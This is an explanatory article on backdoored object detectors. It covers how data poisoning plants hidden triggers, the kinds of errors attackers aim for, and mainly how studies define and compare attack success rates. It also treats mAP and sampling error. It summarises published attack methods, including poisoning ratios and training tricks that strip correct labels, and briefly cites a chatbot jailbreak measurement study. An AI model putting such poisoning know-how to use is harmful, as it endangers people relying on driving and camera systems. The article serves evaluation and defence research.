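# Attack success rate for backdoored object detectors, and what it says about the size of the errors

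## Backdoored object detectors and the scores used to judge them

An object detector is a computer-vision model that locates the objects in an image and assigns each one a class, such as car or person. Driver-assistance systems, security cameras and robots use detectors, usually as the first of several steps. Software in the later steps turns the detector's output into a distance, an identity match or a decision to brake.

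A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model. When the input contains a trigger, such as a printed pattern, a sticker or an ordinary object, the model makes an error that the attacker chose in advance. Otherwise it performs much as an untampered model would. Researchers usually summarise the strength of a backdoor with the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered test cases in which the model does what the attacker intended. ASR measures how often these errors occur, but much less research has examined whether a high ASR also means large errors, such as a distance that is wrong by several metres.

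### What a detector outputs

For each object it finds, a detector returns a rectangular bounding box, a class label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Four numbers define each box, typically the coordinates of its top-left and bottom-right corners. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on the perception systems of autonomous vehicles, represents the output for one camera image as a set of triples, each containing a box, a label and a score. One image may yield dozens of triples or none. Two families of detector appear repeatedly in the backdoor literature. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions of interest and then classifies them, while YOLO predicts boxes and classes in a single pass and runs fast enough for live video.

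The raw output also contains many boxes with low scores, so an application sets a confidence threshold, often 0.5, and discards every box below it. An object can disappear from the final output because its score drops from just above the threshold to just below it.

### How a backdoor enters through the training data

Detectors learn from images that people have annotated with boxes and classes. An attacker who can alter a small part of this data adds the trigger to some images and, in most attacks, changes their annotations to match the desired error. During ordinary training, the model then learns to associate the trigger with the false annotations. The attacker needs no access to the training process, which makes the threat plausible for developers who download public datasets, start from someone else's pretrained model or pay a third party to do the training.

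The amount of altered data can be very small. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) tested face-recognition models with several triggers, which they call "keys", including a pair of glasses. Around 50 altered samples in a training set of about 600,000 images were enough to make a model assign the attacker's chosen identity to more than 90% of triggered test images.

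The poisoning ratio is the share of training examples that the attacker alters. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, defines it as $\epsilon = M/N$, with $M$ altered samples out of $N$. A classifier's samples are images, but a detector's may be images or single objects within them, so readers need to know which was counted before comparing published percentages. *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022), which introduced backdoor attacks on detectors, counts images, and its main experiments use ratios between 10% and 30%. *ShrinkBox* (Shahzad, Hanif and colleagues, 2025) counts only the cars in its training set that meet certain conditions on distance and visibility, 14,800 out of 35,450 annotated objects. Its 4% ratio therefore corresponds to roughly 590 cars, or 1.7% of all the annotated objects.

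### Success rate and accuracy in image classifiers

ASR began with image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole image. Chen and colleagues defined it as the probability that the model gives a triggered input the attacker's target label. They also reported the model's accuracy on ordinary test images, now usually called clean accuracy. This should stay close to the accuracy of a model trained on untouched data, because routine testing would reveal a large drop.

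Later definitions tighten the denominator. *From Internal Diagnosis to External Auditing* (2026), a paper on backdoor defence, restricts ASR to inputs that do not already belong to the target class. For a test set $D$ of images $x$ with true labels $y$, a model $f$, a function $T$ that adds the trigger and a target label $t$, the two scores are:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{|\{(x,y)\in D : y \neq t,\; f(T(x)) = t\}|}{|\{(x,y)\in D : y \neq t\}|}, \qquad \text{clean accuracy} = \frac{|\{(x,y)\in D : f(x) = y\}|}{|D|}$$

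Excluding images of the target class keeps correct predictions from counting as successful attacks. Suppose a test set has ten classes of equal size and the attacker's target is "cat". If the cat images were included, a perfect classifier with no backdoor would have a success rate of 10%, because it would label every cat correctly.

Even with those images removed, a model without a backdoor can have an ASR above zero. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) measured the rate for models trained on entirely clean labels. When the attack was meant to turn trucks into deer, these models classified 0.1% of the triggered truck images as deer. For dogs and cats the figure was 6.1%, because classifiers confuse the two animals even without a backdoor. An ASR of 6% on that pair would therefore not be evidence of a backdoor.

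A backdoored classifier either outputs the target label or it doesn't, so its error has no size, and counting successes captures nearly everything measurable about a single output. A detector also predicts boxes, and a box can be wrong by two pixels or by two hundred.

### Overlap, average precision and mAP

Plain accuracy does not work for detectors either. Padilla, Netto and da Silva point out in *A Survey on Performance Metrics for Object-Detection Algorithms* that any image contains an unlimited number of boxes that a detector should not draw, so there is no sensible way to count the correct rejections that accuracy requires. Detector scores are instead calculated from the predicted and true boxes.

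A scoring program first has to decide whether a predicted box matches a true one. The usual test is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area of overlap}}{\text{area of union}}$$

Suppose a true box measures 100 by 100 pixels and a predicted box of the same size sits 20 pixels to its right. The boxes share 80 × 100 = 8,000 square pixels and together cover 12,000, so their IoU is 0.67. At the common threshold of 0.5, the prediction counts as correct if its class is also right. At a threshold of 0.7, it counts as a false detection and the true object counts as missed.

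Precision is the share of a detector's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that it finds. Lowering the confidence threshold keeps more boxes, which tends to raise recall and reduce precision. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and it summarises this trade-off for one class over all confidence thresholds.

A small case shows the calculation. A test set contains four cars, and the detector returns five boxes labelled "car". The scoring program ranks them by confidence and updates both fractions after each one, here with an IoU threshold of 0.5:

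| Confidence | Match with a true car? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 0.90 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.80 | no | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.60 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 0.40 | no | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

By convention, the precision at each recall level is the highest precision reached at that level or above. The first two steps of 0.25 in recall therefore have a precision of 1.00, the third has 0.75, and the last has zero because the detector never finds the fourth car. AP is 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.69.

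Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes. If a detector has only two classes, with an AP of 0.51 for pedestrians and 0.69 for the other class, its mAP is 0.60. The notation mAP@0.5 means that mAP was computed at the single IoU threshold of 0.5.

The stricter convention comes from COCO, a large public image collection with its own detection contest. *HybriDLA* (2025), a paper on document layout, sets out the formula, which averages over the set of classes $C$ and over ten IoU thresholds $\mathcal{T} = \{0.50, 0.55, \dots, 0.95\}$:

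$$\text{mAP} = \frac{1}{|C|\,|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{c \in C}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \text{AP}_{c,t}$$

Suppose the box with confidence 0.60 in the table is the one displaced by 20 pixels, and the other two correct boxes fit almost perfectly. The displaced box passes the four thresholds from 0.50 to 0.65 and fails the other six, where AP for cars drops to 0.50. The average over all ten thresholds is 0.58, compared with 0.69 at a threshold of 0.50 alone. The gap can be wider on real data. Padilla and colleagues report that YOLO v3 scores 57.9% on COCO at a threshold of 0.5, and 33.0% when averaged over the ten thresholds. They also show that the same detections can get different scores, 26.8% and 24.6% in their example, depending on how the software interpolates the curve.

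For work on backdoors, the important property of these scores is their tolerance of misplaced boxes. At the 0.5 threshold, a box that is off by a fifth of its width counts the same as a perfect one. Averaging over stricter thresholds makes the score more sensitive to placement, but the result is still a proportion and can't be converted to a distance in pixels or metres.

### What the attacker may want

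An attacker has more options with an object detector than with a classifier, because an image can contain several objects, each with a location, a size and a class. Chan and colleagues defined the first four aims below, and later work added the others.

- Object generation makes the detector report something that is not there. A phantom person on a motorway could cause a self-driving car to brake.
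- Object disappearance suppresses the detection of a real object near the trigger. In the experiments in *BadDet*, boxes that vanished had an average confidence below 0.22, whereas boxes of the same class averaged above 0.75 without a trigger, so these objects did not merely slip under the threshold.
- Regional misclassification changes the class of an object next to the trigger and leaves its box where it was.
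- Global misclassification uses one trigger, for example in a corner of the image, to change the class of every object in view.
- A box-size attack keeps the object and its class but alters the dimensions of the box. Shahzad and colleagues shrink the boxes around cars so that software which infers distance from apparent size places the cars too far away.
- A landmark attack applies to related models that output points, such as positions along a lane marking or the joints of a body, and displaces those points. Khan and colleagues include a study in which traffic cones served as the trigger against a lane detector.

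Terminology varies somewhat. Zeng, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *ODPure*, for instance, treat both kinds of class change as a single "object misclassification attack".

Generation, disappearance and misclassification attacks resemble attacks on classifiers because an observer can tell fairly directly whether the error occurred. Size and landmark attacks produce errors that vary in degree. To compute a success rate for them, researchers must choose how much shrinkage or displacement counts as success, and the rate depends on that choice.

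### Frequency, ordinary performance and size of error

Readers of a backdoor study may want to know how often the backdoor fires, how large the resulting errors are, and how well the detector works on images without the trigger. ASR measures how often the backdoor fires, using a formula that depends on the attacker's aim. Clean mAP measures performance on images without the trigger, in place of clean accuracy. Recent papers such as *CIS-BA* (2025) and *BadDet+* (2026) report both ASR and clean mAP.

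An attack success rate (ASR) is hard to interpret on its own. *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025) studies detectors that search for whatever classes a text prompt names. It reports an ASR of 1.0 for disappearance attacks throughout one set of experiments, but warns that in many cases the detector may be suppressing the target class indiscriminately. A detector that never finds any cars would get a perfect ASR for making cars disappear, with or without a trigger.

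Neither score gives the size of the error, which is the open question. Where the final output is a quantity, the standard measure is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average gap between estimate and truth in the units of the quantity itself:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\hat{d}_i - d_i|$$

If three cars are 20, 30 and 40 metres away and the system estimates 21, 28 and 46, the errors are 1, 2 and 6 metres, and the mean absolute error (MAE) is their average, 3 metres. Shahzad and colleagues are among the few who report an MAE for a backdoored detector. In their strongest case, the MAE of the distance estimates rose from 1.67 to 5.51 metres. When triggered images were scored against the attacker's shrunken boxes, the average precision (AP) for cars stayed within 1.5 percentage points of its clean value at poisoning ratios of 10% to 20%.

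A wrong distance is only an intermediate result. *SoK* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a review of 53 papers on attacks and defences in autonomous driving, distinguishes two levels of evaluation. Component-level tests measure only the output of the attacked model, for example its detection rate. System-level tests measure how the vehicle drives when tracking, planning and control are all running, either in simulation or on the road. An error at the first level may have no effect at the second. The missed object may be too far away to matter for emergency braking, or the tracking software may fill in a few frames in which the detector loses it. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks with more than 70% misdetection at component level could still fail to change the behaviour of the full system. But Khan and colleagues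 describe a pipeline in which each module takes the previous one's output as correct, so a single perception error may lead to a faulty predicted trajectory and then to sudden braking or a collision.

Few existing tests could settle which of these happens. Shen and colleagues found that 74.6% of the works in their review tested only at the component level, and that only 7.4% of those on camera object detection included any system-level test. Most of the attacks in both driving reviews manipulate the scene or the sensor while the vehicle is running, and backdoors planted during training make up a small part of the evidence.

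## How studies define attack success rate for detectors

Researchers who study backdoored detectors agree that attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered cases in which the attack works, but they disagree about what a case is. Some count objects, while others count whole images or video frames. They also use different tests for whether the attack worked. The same detections can produce a rate of 50% under one published definition and 80% under another.

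### The original formulas

In *BadDet*, Chan and colleagues defined ASR for each of their four attack aims. They counted only boxes with confidence and IoU both above 0.5. The target class is the class the attacker wants to add, remove or substitute, and in their main experiments it was always "person". The ranges below cover two detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, and two image collections, COCO and the smaller PASCAL VOC.

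| Aim | What counts as a success | Divided by | Reported ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object generation | A box of the target class appears on a trigger | All triggers | 95.4–98.3% |
| Regional misclassification | An object with a trigger on it changes to the target class | All objects of other classes | 59.4–88.2% |
| Global misclassification | An object anywhere in the image changes to the target class | All objects of other classes | 47.4–75.7% |
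| Object disappearance | An object of the target class loses its box | All objects of the target class | 55.3–80.0% |

For generation, a phantom person counts only if it appears in the planned location, a box 30 pixels wide and 60 pixels tall centred on a 9 by 9 pixel trigger. For disappearance, an object counts as vanished even if its confidence only drops from just above 0.5 to just below it.

In the disappearance formula, the total includes objects that the detector never found. These objects can't vanish, so they never count as successes. If a detector finds 80% of the people in ordinary images, its ASR cannot exceed 80%, even if the trigger hides every one of them.

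Undetected objects also lower the success rates of misclassification attacks. With Faster R-CNN, regional misclassification succeeded for 88.2% of objects in PASCAL VOC and 62.8% in COCO. Chan and colleagues attribute the gap to the many small objects in COCO, which the backdoored model fails to detect even with a trigger on them. Part of the gap therefore comes from the detector's ordinary weakness with small objects.

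Chan and colleagues also checked whether objects disappeared just because the trigger, a patch of 29 by 29 pixels, covered them up. They put the patch on the same kinds of images and ran detectors without a backdoor. The ASR stayed below 5%, so the patch alone explains few of the disappearances.

### Counting only objects the detector can find

One way to deal with undetected objects is to leave them out altogether. Yin, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Backdoor*, do this for detectors that work with thermal cameras, which record heat instead of visible light. Their attacks make cars disappear or turn cars into people, and the trigger is a patch with a chosen temperature. They first run the backdoored model on the images without triggers and note which cars it finds. Only those cars enter the calculation:

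$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{cars found without the trigger and successfully attacked with it}}{\text{cars found without the trigger}}$$

This removes ordinary misses from both the numerator and the denominator, so the rate can reach 100% even for a mediocre detector. The drawback is that the backdoored model's own detections determine which cars count. If the poisoned training data makes the model miss many ordinary cars, those cars drop out of the calculation.

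One attack that Yin and colleagues tested affects every car within a set distance of a single trigger. They trained models with six distances, from 50 to 300 pixels. The 300-pixel model had the highest ASR, 98.19%. It was also the most damaged, with average precision on untriggered images down by 16.4 percentage points for cars and 31.8 for people.

The choice of test cases can also raise the attack success rate. Yin and colleagues noticed that the attack weakened near the edge of the affected area. So in their main comparison of detectors, they trained with a radius of 150 pixels and tested with a radius of 120, which left out the cars hardest to attack.

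### Testing one object at a time

Chan and colleagues put a trigger on every eligible object in an image at once, so an object may respond to a neighbour's trigger as well as its own. *BadDet+* avoids this by making a separate copy of the image for each object and placing one trigger in each copy, so an image with six eligible objects yields six test cases.

In this scheme, a disappearance succeeds if the detector does not report the object's original class at an IoU of 0.5. An object counts as a success even if the detector also misses it without the trigger, so ordinary misses raise the rate, whereas they lower it in *BadDet*.

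A size limit reduces this effect. The trigger's width is 10% of the object's shorter side, and the researchers discard triggers smaller than 4 pixels. This excludes objects whose shorter side is under 40 pixels, which are often the ones detectors miss. The published rates therefore apply only to fairly large objects.

The definitions also differ on what counts as a disappearance. Suppose the trigger makes the detector label a car as a truck without moving its box. *BadDet+* counts this as a disappearance because the detector no longer reports a car, but Yin and colleagues' formula does not, because a box still covers the car.

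### Counting images

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *DETOUR*, attack detection transformers, a newer family of detectors, and use an ordinary mug as the trigger. An appendix defines ASR as a share of images, with a different condition for each aim:

- Targeted misclassification succeeds if at least one box has the target class and overlaps a real object sufficiently. Objects that already belonged to the target class do not count.
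- Targeted generation succeeds if at least one box has the target class and overlaps no real object sufficiently.
- Targeted disappearance succeeds only if the detector finds none of the objects of the target class.

A misclassification attack counts as successful if it affects at least one object, whereas a disappearance attack fails if the detector still finds even one. The two success rates are therefore not comparable, even within the same paper.

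The generation rule is also looser than the one in *BadDet*, because the new box can be anywhere in the image. An ordinary false detection of a person far from the mug would satisfy it. The disappearance formula does not exclude images that never contained the target class, which meet its condition automatically.

The main text of *DETOUR* instead describes ASR as a percentage of objects. The two descriptions give different rates whenever images contain several objects, and it is unclear which one the published figures follow.

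### Video frames and false triggers

The trigger in *CIS-BA* is an arrangement of ordinary objects, here a person holding an umbrella overhead. The researchers filmed nine videos and classed a frame as positive if the person and umbrella were in the right relative position. ASR is the share of positive frames in which the detector misclassifies or fails to detect the person. When an attack targets both the person and the umbrella, a frame counts as a success only if both attacks work.

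With this kind of trigger, an umbrella can be in the picture but a little too far to one side to count, a problem that printed patterns mostly avoid because they are either present or not. The paper therefore adds a false trigger rate, the share of negative frames in which the attack occurs anyway. Negative frames show a person and an umbrella in positions that should not activate the backdoor.

Over three videos, the average false trigger rate ranged from 0.47% to 3.92%, depending on the detector and the attack. In one video, a backdoored YOLOv8 model had a much higher rate, misclassifying the person in 10.99% of negative frames and 92.47% of positive ones. Most errors of both kinds occurred when the umbrella was near the boundary between the two sets of positions.

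For disappearance attacks, the false trigger rate includes frames in which the detector would have missed the person even without a backdoor, so it is an upper limit on how often the backdoor itself misfires.

Yin and colleagues measured something similar but call it ASR. They trained backdoors to respond to triggers in one temperature range, then tested triggers outside it. In simulated tests of triggers placed on cars, the attack still worked in 5.1% to 21.9% of cases. An earlier version had responded to more than half of the wrong triggers, so they added correctly labeled training images containing triggers at the wrong temperature.

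### One set of detections, five rates

A small example shows how much the definitions matter. An attacker wants a detector to miss people. Image A contains four people with triggers, and the detector misses three of them. Image B contains one person with a trigger, and the detector misses that person too.

Four of the five people have vanished, so the rate per object is 80%. If an image counts as a success when at least one person vanishes, both images qualify and the rate is 100%. If everyone in the image must vanish, only image B qualifies and the rate is 50%.

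Suppose the detector misses one of the vanished people in image A even without a trigger. Then the attack caused only three disappearances among the four people the detector could find.

| Rule | Calculation | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Every undetected person counts as a success (*BadDet+*) | 4 of 5 people | 80% |
| Only people found without the trigger can count as successes, but everyone is in the total (Chan and colleagues) | 3 of 5 people | 60% |
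| Only people found without the trigger are in the calculation at all (Yin and colleagues) | 3 of 4 people | 75% |
| At least one person in the image must be undetected | 2 of 2 images | 100% |
| Everyone in the image must be undetected (Liu and colleagues) | 1 of 2 images | 50% |

Liu and colleagues use the equivalent of the 100% rule for misclassification, but they do not use the rule for disappearance. If the detector had labelled the same four people as cars instead of missing them, the appendix's formula would give an attack success rate of 100%.

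Each of these rules is valid for some purpose. A rate per object measures how reliably a trigger hides the object carrying it. The share of images in which nobody is detected is more useful for judging whether a whole group, such as a group of burglars, could pass a camera unseen.

### What the rates leave out

**Duplicate boxes.** A detector may draw two boxes around one car, one labelled "person" and the other "car". If the attacker wanted the car to be detected as a person, most formulas count this as a success, even though the output still includes the correct detection. *BadDet+* therefore reports the true detection rate (TDR), the share of triggered objects still detected under their correct class, alongside ASR.

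**Crowded images.** Rates per image depend on how many objects each image contains. If a trigger changes each object's class with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of $n$ objects changes is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.2$, the attack succeeds in 20% of images that contain one object and in 89% of images that contain ten. For disappearance, where every object must vanish, the probability is $p^n$, which falls as the number of objects grows. A trigger that hides each object 90% of the time hides all ten objects in an image only 35% of the time. In both cases, the success rate changes with the number of objects even though the backdoor is equally strong.

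A stricter IoU threshold makes misclassification harder to achieve, because the relabelled box must fit the object more closely. Generation becomes harder under the rule in *BadDet*, because the false box must fit the planned one more closely, but easier under the rule in *DETOUR*, because a false box may overlap a real object more and still count as new. Disappearance becomes easier, because a badly placed box no longer counts as a detection. At a threshold of 0.7, an object whose box has an IoU of 0.67 counts as having disappeared, although the detector still reports it in nearly the right place.

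The threshold may matter little when the boxes fit well. For the misclassification attack in *BadDet+*, ASR stayed stable as the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.8 and began to fall only above 0.8. This is reassuring about ASR for attacks that leave the box unchanged, but not for attacks on box size or landmarks.

**Trigger position.** Most tests put the trigger where it was during training. Liu and colleagues also moved it across the whole image in 50-pixel steps and averaged the rates. A simple patch trained in the top-left corner made the target class disappear 99.6% of the time when it was in that corner, but only 9.7% of the time on average over all positions. Their attack, which they trained with the trigger in many places, scored 99.8% and 99.4% on the same two measures.

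**Averages over classes.** In *AnywhereDoor*, Lu, Shan and colleagues (2025) built a backdoor that lets the attacker choose the error at the time of use, for example which class to change into which. They report a separate ASR for each aim. For attacks on specific classes, they average over all the possible choices. Misclassification on PASCAL VOC has hundreds of these, and the average with Faster R-CNN was 80.6%. The ASR for a particular pair of classes may be much higher or lower.

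Averaging the success rates of each class gives rare classes as much weight as common ones. Lu and colleagues point out that PASCAL VOC contains 21 times as many people as buses. Suppose an attack hides 90% of 2,100 people and 50% of 100 buses. The average of the two class rates is 70%, but the rate over all 2,200 objects is 88%.

### When two rates can be compared

Papers often present a higher ASR as evidence of a better attack. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines when such conclusions hold. Its cases come from red teaming of generative AI, in which testers try to make systems such as chatbots misbehave, but much of the argument applies to detectors too because it is about how researchers define and measure a rate.

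They set two conditions. Under "conceptual coherence", the two rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare. A medical trial would break this condition if it compared two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Under "measurement validity", each rate must accurately measure the quantity it is supposed to estimate.

One of their examples is a paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method of getting a chatbot to comply with harmful requests, and 31% for a rival method. The 89% came from generating 392 responses to each request and judging the most promising one, which is nearly the same as asking whether any of the 392 succeeded. The rival method's rate was based on a single response to each request.

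If one attempt succeeds only 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent attempts is

$$1-(1-0.01)^{392} \approx 0.98$$

The gap between 89% and 31% therefore does not show which method is more effective. The same arithmetic applies to crowded images, where an image with ten objects gives the attacker ten attempts if one relabelled object is enough to count as a success.

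The same condition rules out some comparisons between detector papers. In *BadDet*, Chan and colleagues report a disappearance rate of 80.0% at best, and in *DETOUR*, Liu and colleagues report 99.8% for their targeted version. The newer attack may well be stronger, but we can't conclude that from these two rates because the studies measured different things under different conditions. The formula in *BadDet* counts objects, while the appendix to *DETOUR* counts images. Chan and colleagues altered 20% of the training images and assumed that the attacker had no access to the training process. Liu and colleagues altered 70%, assumed that the attacker controlled training completely, and used a different kind of detector.

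The second condition can fail even when two studies use the same formula. Chouldechova and colleagues consider a judge, meaning the person or program that decides whether each attempt succeeded. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, $\text{TPR}$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and $\text{FPR}$ the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected result is

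$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

In one example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 46% and 60% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems.

For detectors, the rule for counting successes serves as the judge, and its false positives are objects the detector would have missed without the backdoor. Suppose that a backdoor hides 70% of objects and that the rule counts every undetected object as a success. If the detector would have missed 10% of the remaining objects anyway, the measured ASR is 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 73%. If it would have missed 40% of them, perhaps because the test images contain many small objects, the measured ASR is 82%, even though the backdoor is equally strong.

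Running the same test on a detector without a backdoor, as Chan and colleagues did, shows roughly how large this effect is. Otherwise, a fair comparison needs the same test images, trigger positions, thresholds and counting rule for both attacks.

### Sampling error

Even a fair comparison can mislead if the test is small, since another set of images would give a somewhat different rate. If the test cases are independent, the standard error of a rate $p$ measured on $n$ cases is

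$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The measured rate lies within two standard errors of the true rate about 95% of the time. For an ASR of 90% measured on 100 objects, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so the margin is about 6 points either way. With 1,000 objects, the margin is about 2 points.

The difference between two rates is less certain than either rate. If one attack succeeds on 90% of objects and another on 94%, each tested on its own set of 100, the standard error of the difference is 3.8 points, so the 4-point gap could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 objects each, the standard error falls to 1.2 points and chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

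These formulas assume that each case provides new information, which is rarely true of objects in the same image because they share lighting, camera angle and image quality. In a global misclassification attack they also share a single trigger, so if the detector fails to recognise it, all the objects are likely to keep their correct classes. Testing one object at a time does not solve the problem, because the copies of an image still have the same background.

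Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size. For $n$ objects in images of $m$ objects each, where $\rho$ is the correlation between outcomes in the same image, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If a test contains 1,000 objects, ten in each of 100 images, and outcomes within an image have a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size is 1,000 / 3.7, or about 270. For an ASR of 90%, this increases the margin of error from about 2 percentage points to almost 4.

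Video makes the dependence even stronger. The cameras in *CIS-BA* recorded 60 frames per second, so neighbouring frames are almost identical. In the three videos with varying umbrella positions, the misclassification attack on YOLOv3 succeeded in 98.77%, 99.42% and 95.68% of positive frames. Treating all 7,921 of these frames as independent gives a standard error of less than 0.2 points. Treating each video as one observation gives about 1.2 points, roughly seven times as large. Three videos are too few to estimate this second standard error well.

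## Attack success rate beside clean accuracy and mean average precision

Besides attack success rate (ASR) and clean mAP, many studies of backdoored detectors report poisoned mAP, the score on images with triggers. These numbers often seem to conflict. One backdoored detector has an ASR above 99% but still correctly recognises three quarters of the triggered objects. Another has a poisoned mAP below 4%, although it detects more than half of the triggered objects.

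### Clean mAP and ordinary testing

A developer who receives a detector from someone else can't measure its ASR without knowing the trigger. The developer can only check its mAP on ordinary test images. A backdoor therefore has to leave clean mAP almost unchanged to stay hidden, as *CIS-BA* notes.

The results in *BadDet+* suggest how much a backdoor usually lowers mAP. FCOS, a single-pass detector, has an mAP of 39.2% on COCO without a backdoor, 36.1% with the class-changing attack from *BadDet*, and 38.2% with the newer paper's own attack, also called BadDet+. A developer with no untampered copy for comparison could easily overlook a loss of one to three points.

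Some attacks lower clean mAP enough for a routine test to reveal them. *Untargeted Backdoor Attack against Object Detection* (2022) introduced UBA, which hides any object that carries the trigger, whatever its class. In the original experiments, UBA lowered the clean mAP of Faster R-CNN only from 37.4% to 36.9%. When *BadDet+* repeated the attack with a different trigger, clean mAP fell from 37.0% to 20.4%.

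The result also depends on the baseline. In *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning*, Raj and Arora imagine a customer who pays someone to adapt a general-purpose detector to the customer's own images. The contractor plants a backdoor while adapting the detector through prompt tuning, which trains a small set of extra inputs and leaves the original model's weights unchanged.

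The customer would naturally compare the adapted detector with the original, whose score Raj and Arora call "zero-shot". On a collection of vehicle images, mAP rose from 61.5% zero-shot to 64.9% with the backdoored model, so the customer would see an improvement. Tuning only the text inputs, without a backdoor, gave 66.8%, about two points higher than the backdoored model, but the customer would never see this clean model.

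### Two kinds of poisoned mAP

To calculate mAP on triggered images, researchers have to choose whether to compare the detector's output with the true labels or with the labels the attacker wants it to report.

Suppose a car carries a trigger meant to make the detector label it "person", and the detector draws a box with that label in the right place. The box is a correct detection under the attacker's labels, but under the true labels it is a false detection of a person, and the car counts as missed. A successful class-changing attack therefore raises the score against the attacker's labels and lowers the score against the true ones.

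Chan and colleagues calculate both. The table shows their results for Faster R-CNN at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Attack and images | Clean mAP | Poisoned mAP, attacker's labels | Poisoned mAP, true labels | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional misclassification, PASCAL VOC | 67.2% | 80.3% | 29.1% | 88.2% |
| Regional misclassification, COCO | 36.1% | 56.7% | 5.3% | 62.8% |
| Global misclassification, PASCAL VOC | 66.4% | 59.6% | 57.3% | 61.5% |
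| Global misclassification, COCO | 35.3% | 37.5% | 16.9% | 47.4% |
| Disappearance, PASCAL VOC | 76.7% | 76.7% | 74.5% | 67.3% |
| Disappearance, COCO | 36.9% | 36.5% | 36.1% | 80.0% |

For regional misclassification on PASCAL VOC, the score against the attacker's labels is 13 points higher than clean mAP. The attacker labels every object as a person, so the mean covers only one class and the detector no longer has to tell 20 classes apart. The higher score therefore does not mean that the detector works better with triggers in the image.

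The table also contains two attacks with almost the same ASR but very different drops in mAP. Regional misclassification on COCO has an ASR of 62.8%, and mAP against the true labels falls by 85% of its clean value. Global misclassification on PASCAL VOC has an ASR of 61.5%, and mAP falls by 14%. The datasets differ, so the comparison is rough.

The small mAP loss in the PASCAL VOC case has two plausible explanations. The attack may have changed mainly the common classes, which would affect ASR more than mAP because ASR counts objects, whereas mAP gives every class equal weight. The detector may also have kept many of the correct labels alongside the false ones.

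In the disappearance attacks, poisoned mAP barely changes under either set of labels, because the attacks hide only people. On PASCAL VOC, average precision (AP) for people, measured against the true labels, fell from 76.6% to 27.1%. People are one of 20 classes, so that loss of 49.5 points lowers the mean by only about 2.5 points. COCO has 80 classes, so a similar loss there would lower the mean by about 0.6 points.

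Chan and colleagues expected this and also report AP for the target class alone, measured against the true labels. The attacker's labels can't be used for this because they contain no people.

A poisoned mAP close to clean mAP suggests that the trigger did little overall damage if it is scored against the true labels, but if it is scored against the attacker's labels, it can mean that the detector closely reproduces the attacker's intended errors, as in the box-shrinking results of Shahzad and colleagues.

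### False labels next to true ones

ASR ignores any correct label that remains beside the false one, which is why *BadDet+* also reports the true detection rate (TDR).

Suppose a test puts triggers on 100 stop signs. The detector gives 95 of them a false label, so ASR is 95%, and still gives 80 of them the correct label, so TDR is 80%. At least 75 signs must have both labels, because 95 and 80 add up to 175, which is 75 more than the number of signs. The false label therefore replaces the correct one on only 15 to 20 signs.

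The same reasoning works for any pair of rates. If $R$ is the share of objects that have only the false label, then

$$\max(0,\ \text{ASR}-\text{TDR}) \;\le\; R \;\le\; \min(\text{ASR},\ 1-\text{TDR})$$

The next table applies these limits to results from *BadDet+*. The photographs of real signs come from a separate collection, and the rates for them are averages over several trigger positions.

| Test | Attack | ASR | TDR | Objects with only the false label |
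|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, FCOS | BadDet | 99.45% | 75.94% | 23.5–24.1% |
| COCO, FCOS | BadDet+ | 99.28% | 2.78% | 96.5–97.2% |
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | BadDet | 99.48% | 44.74% | 54.7–55.3% |
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | BadDet+ | 99.45% | 3.18% | 96.3–96.8% |
| Real signs, Faster R-CNN | BadDet | 94.06% | 99.01% | 0–1.0% |
| Real signs, Faster R-CNN | BadDet+ | 89.80% | 26.79% | 63.0–73.2% |
| Real signs, YOLOv5 | BadDet | 82.08% | 21.77% | 60.3–78.2% |
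| Real signs, YOLOv5 | BadDet+ | 67.66% | 30.90% | 36.8–67.7% |

On COCO with FCOS, the two attacks have about the same ASR, but the older one removes the true label from about a quarter of the objects and the newer one from almost all of them. On real signs with Faster R-CNN, the older attack has the higher ASR even though it replaces the label on fewer than 1% of the signs.

The effect of a duplicate label depends on the software that receives it. A car that gets both "stop" and "speed limit" for the same sign might act on the label with the higher confidence, or it might stop to be safe. Neither ASR nor TDR records which label has the higher confidence, so the two rates cannot show whether the car would stop.

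The BadDet+ attack removes the original label by adding a penalty during training whenever a box that overlaps a triggered object still has high confidence in the object's original class. The attacker must therefore control training, whereas the attack in *BadDet* requires only altered data.
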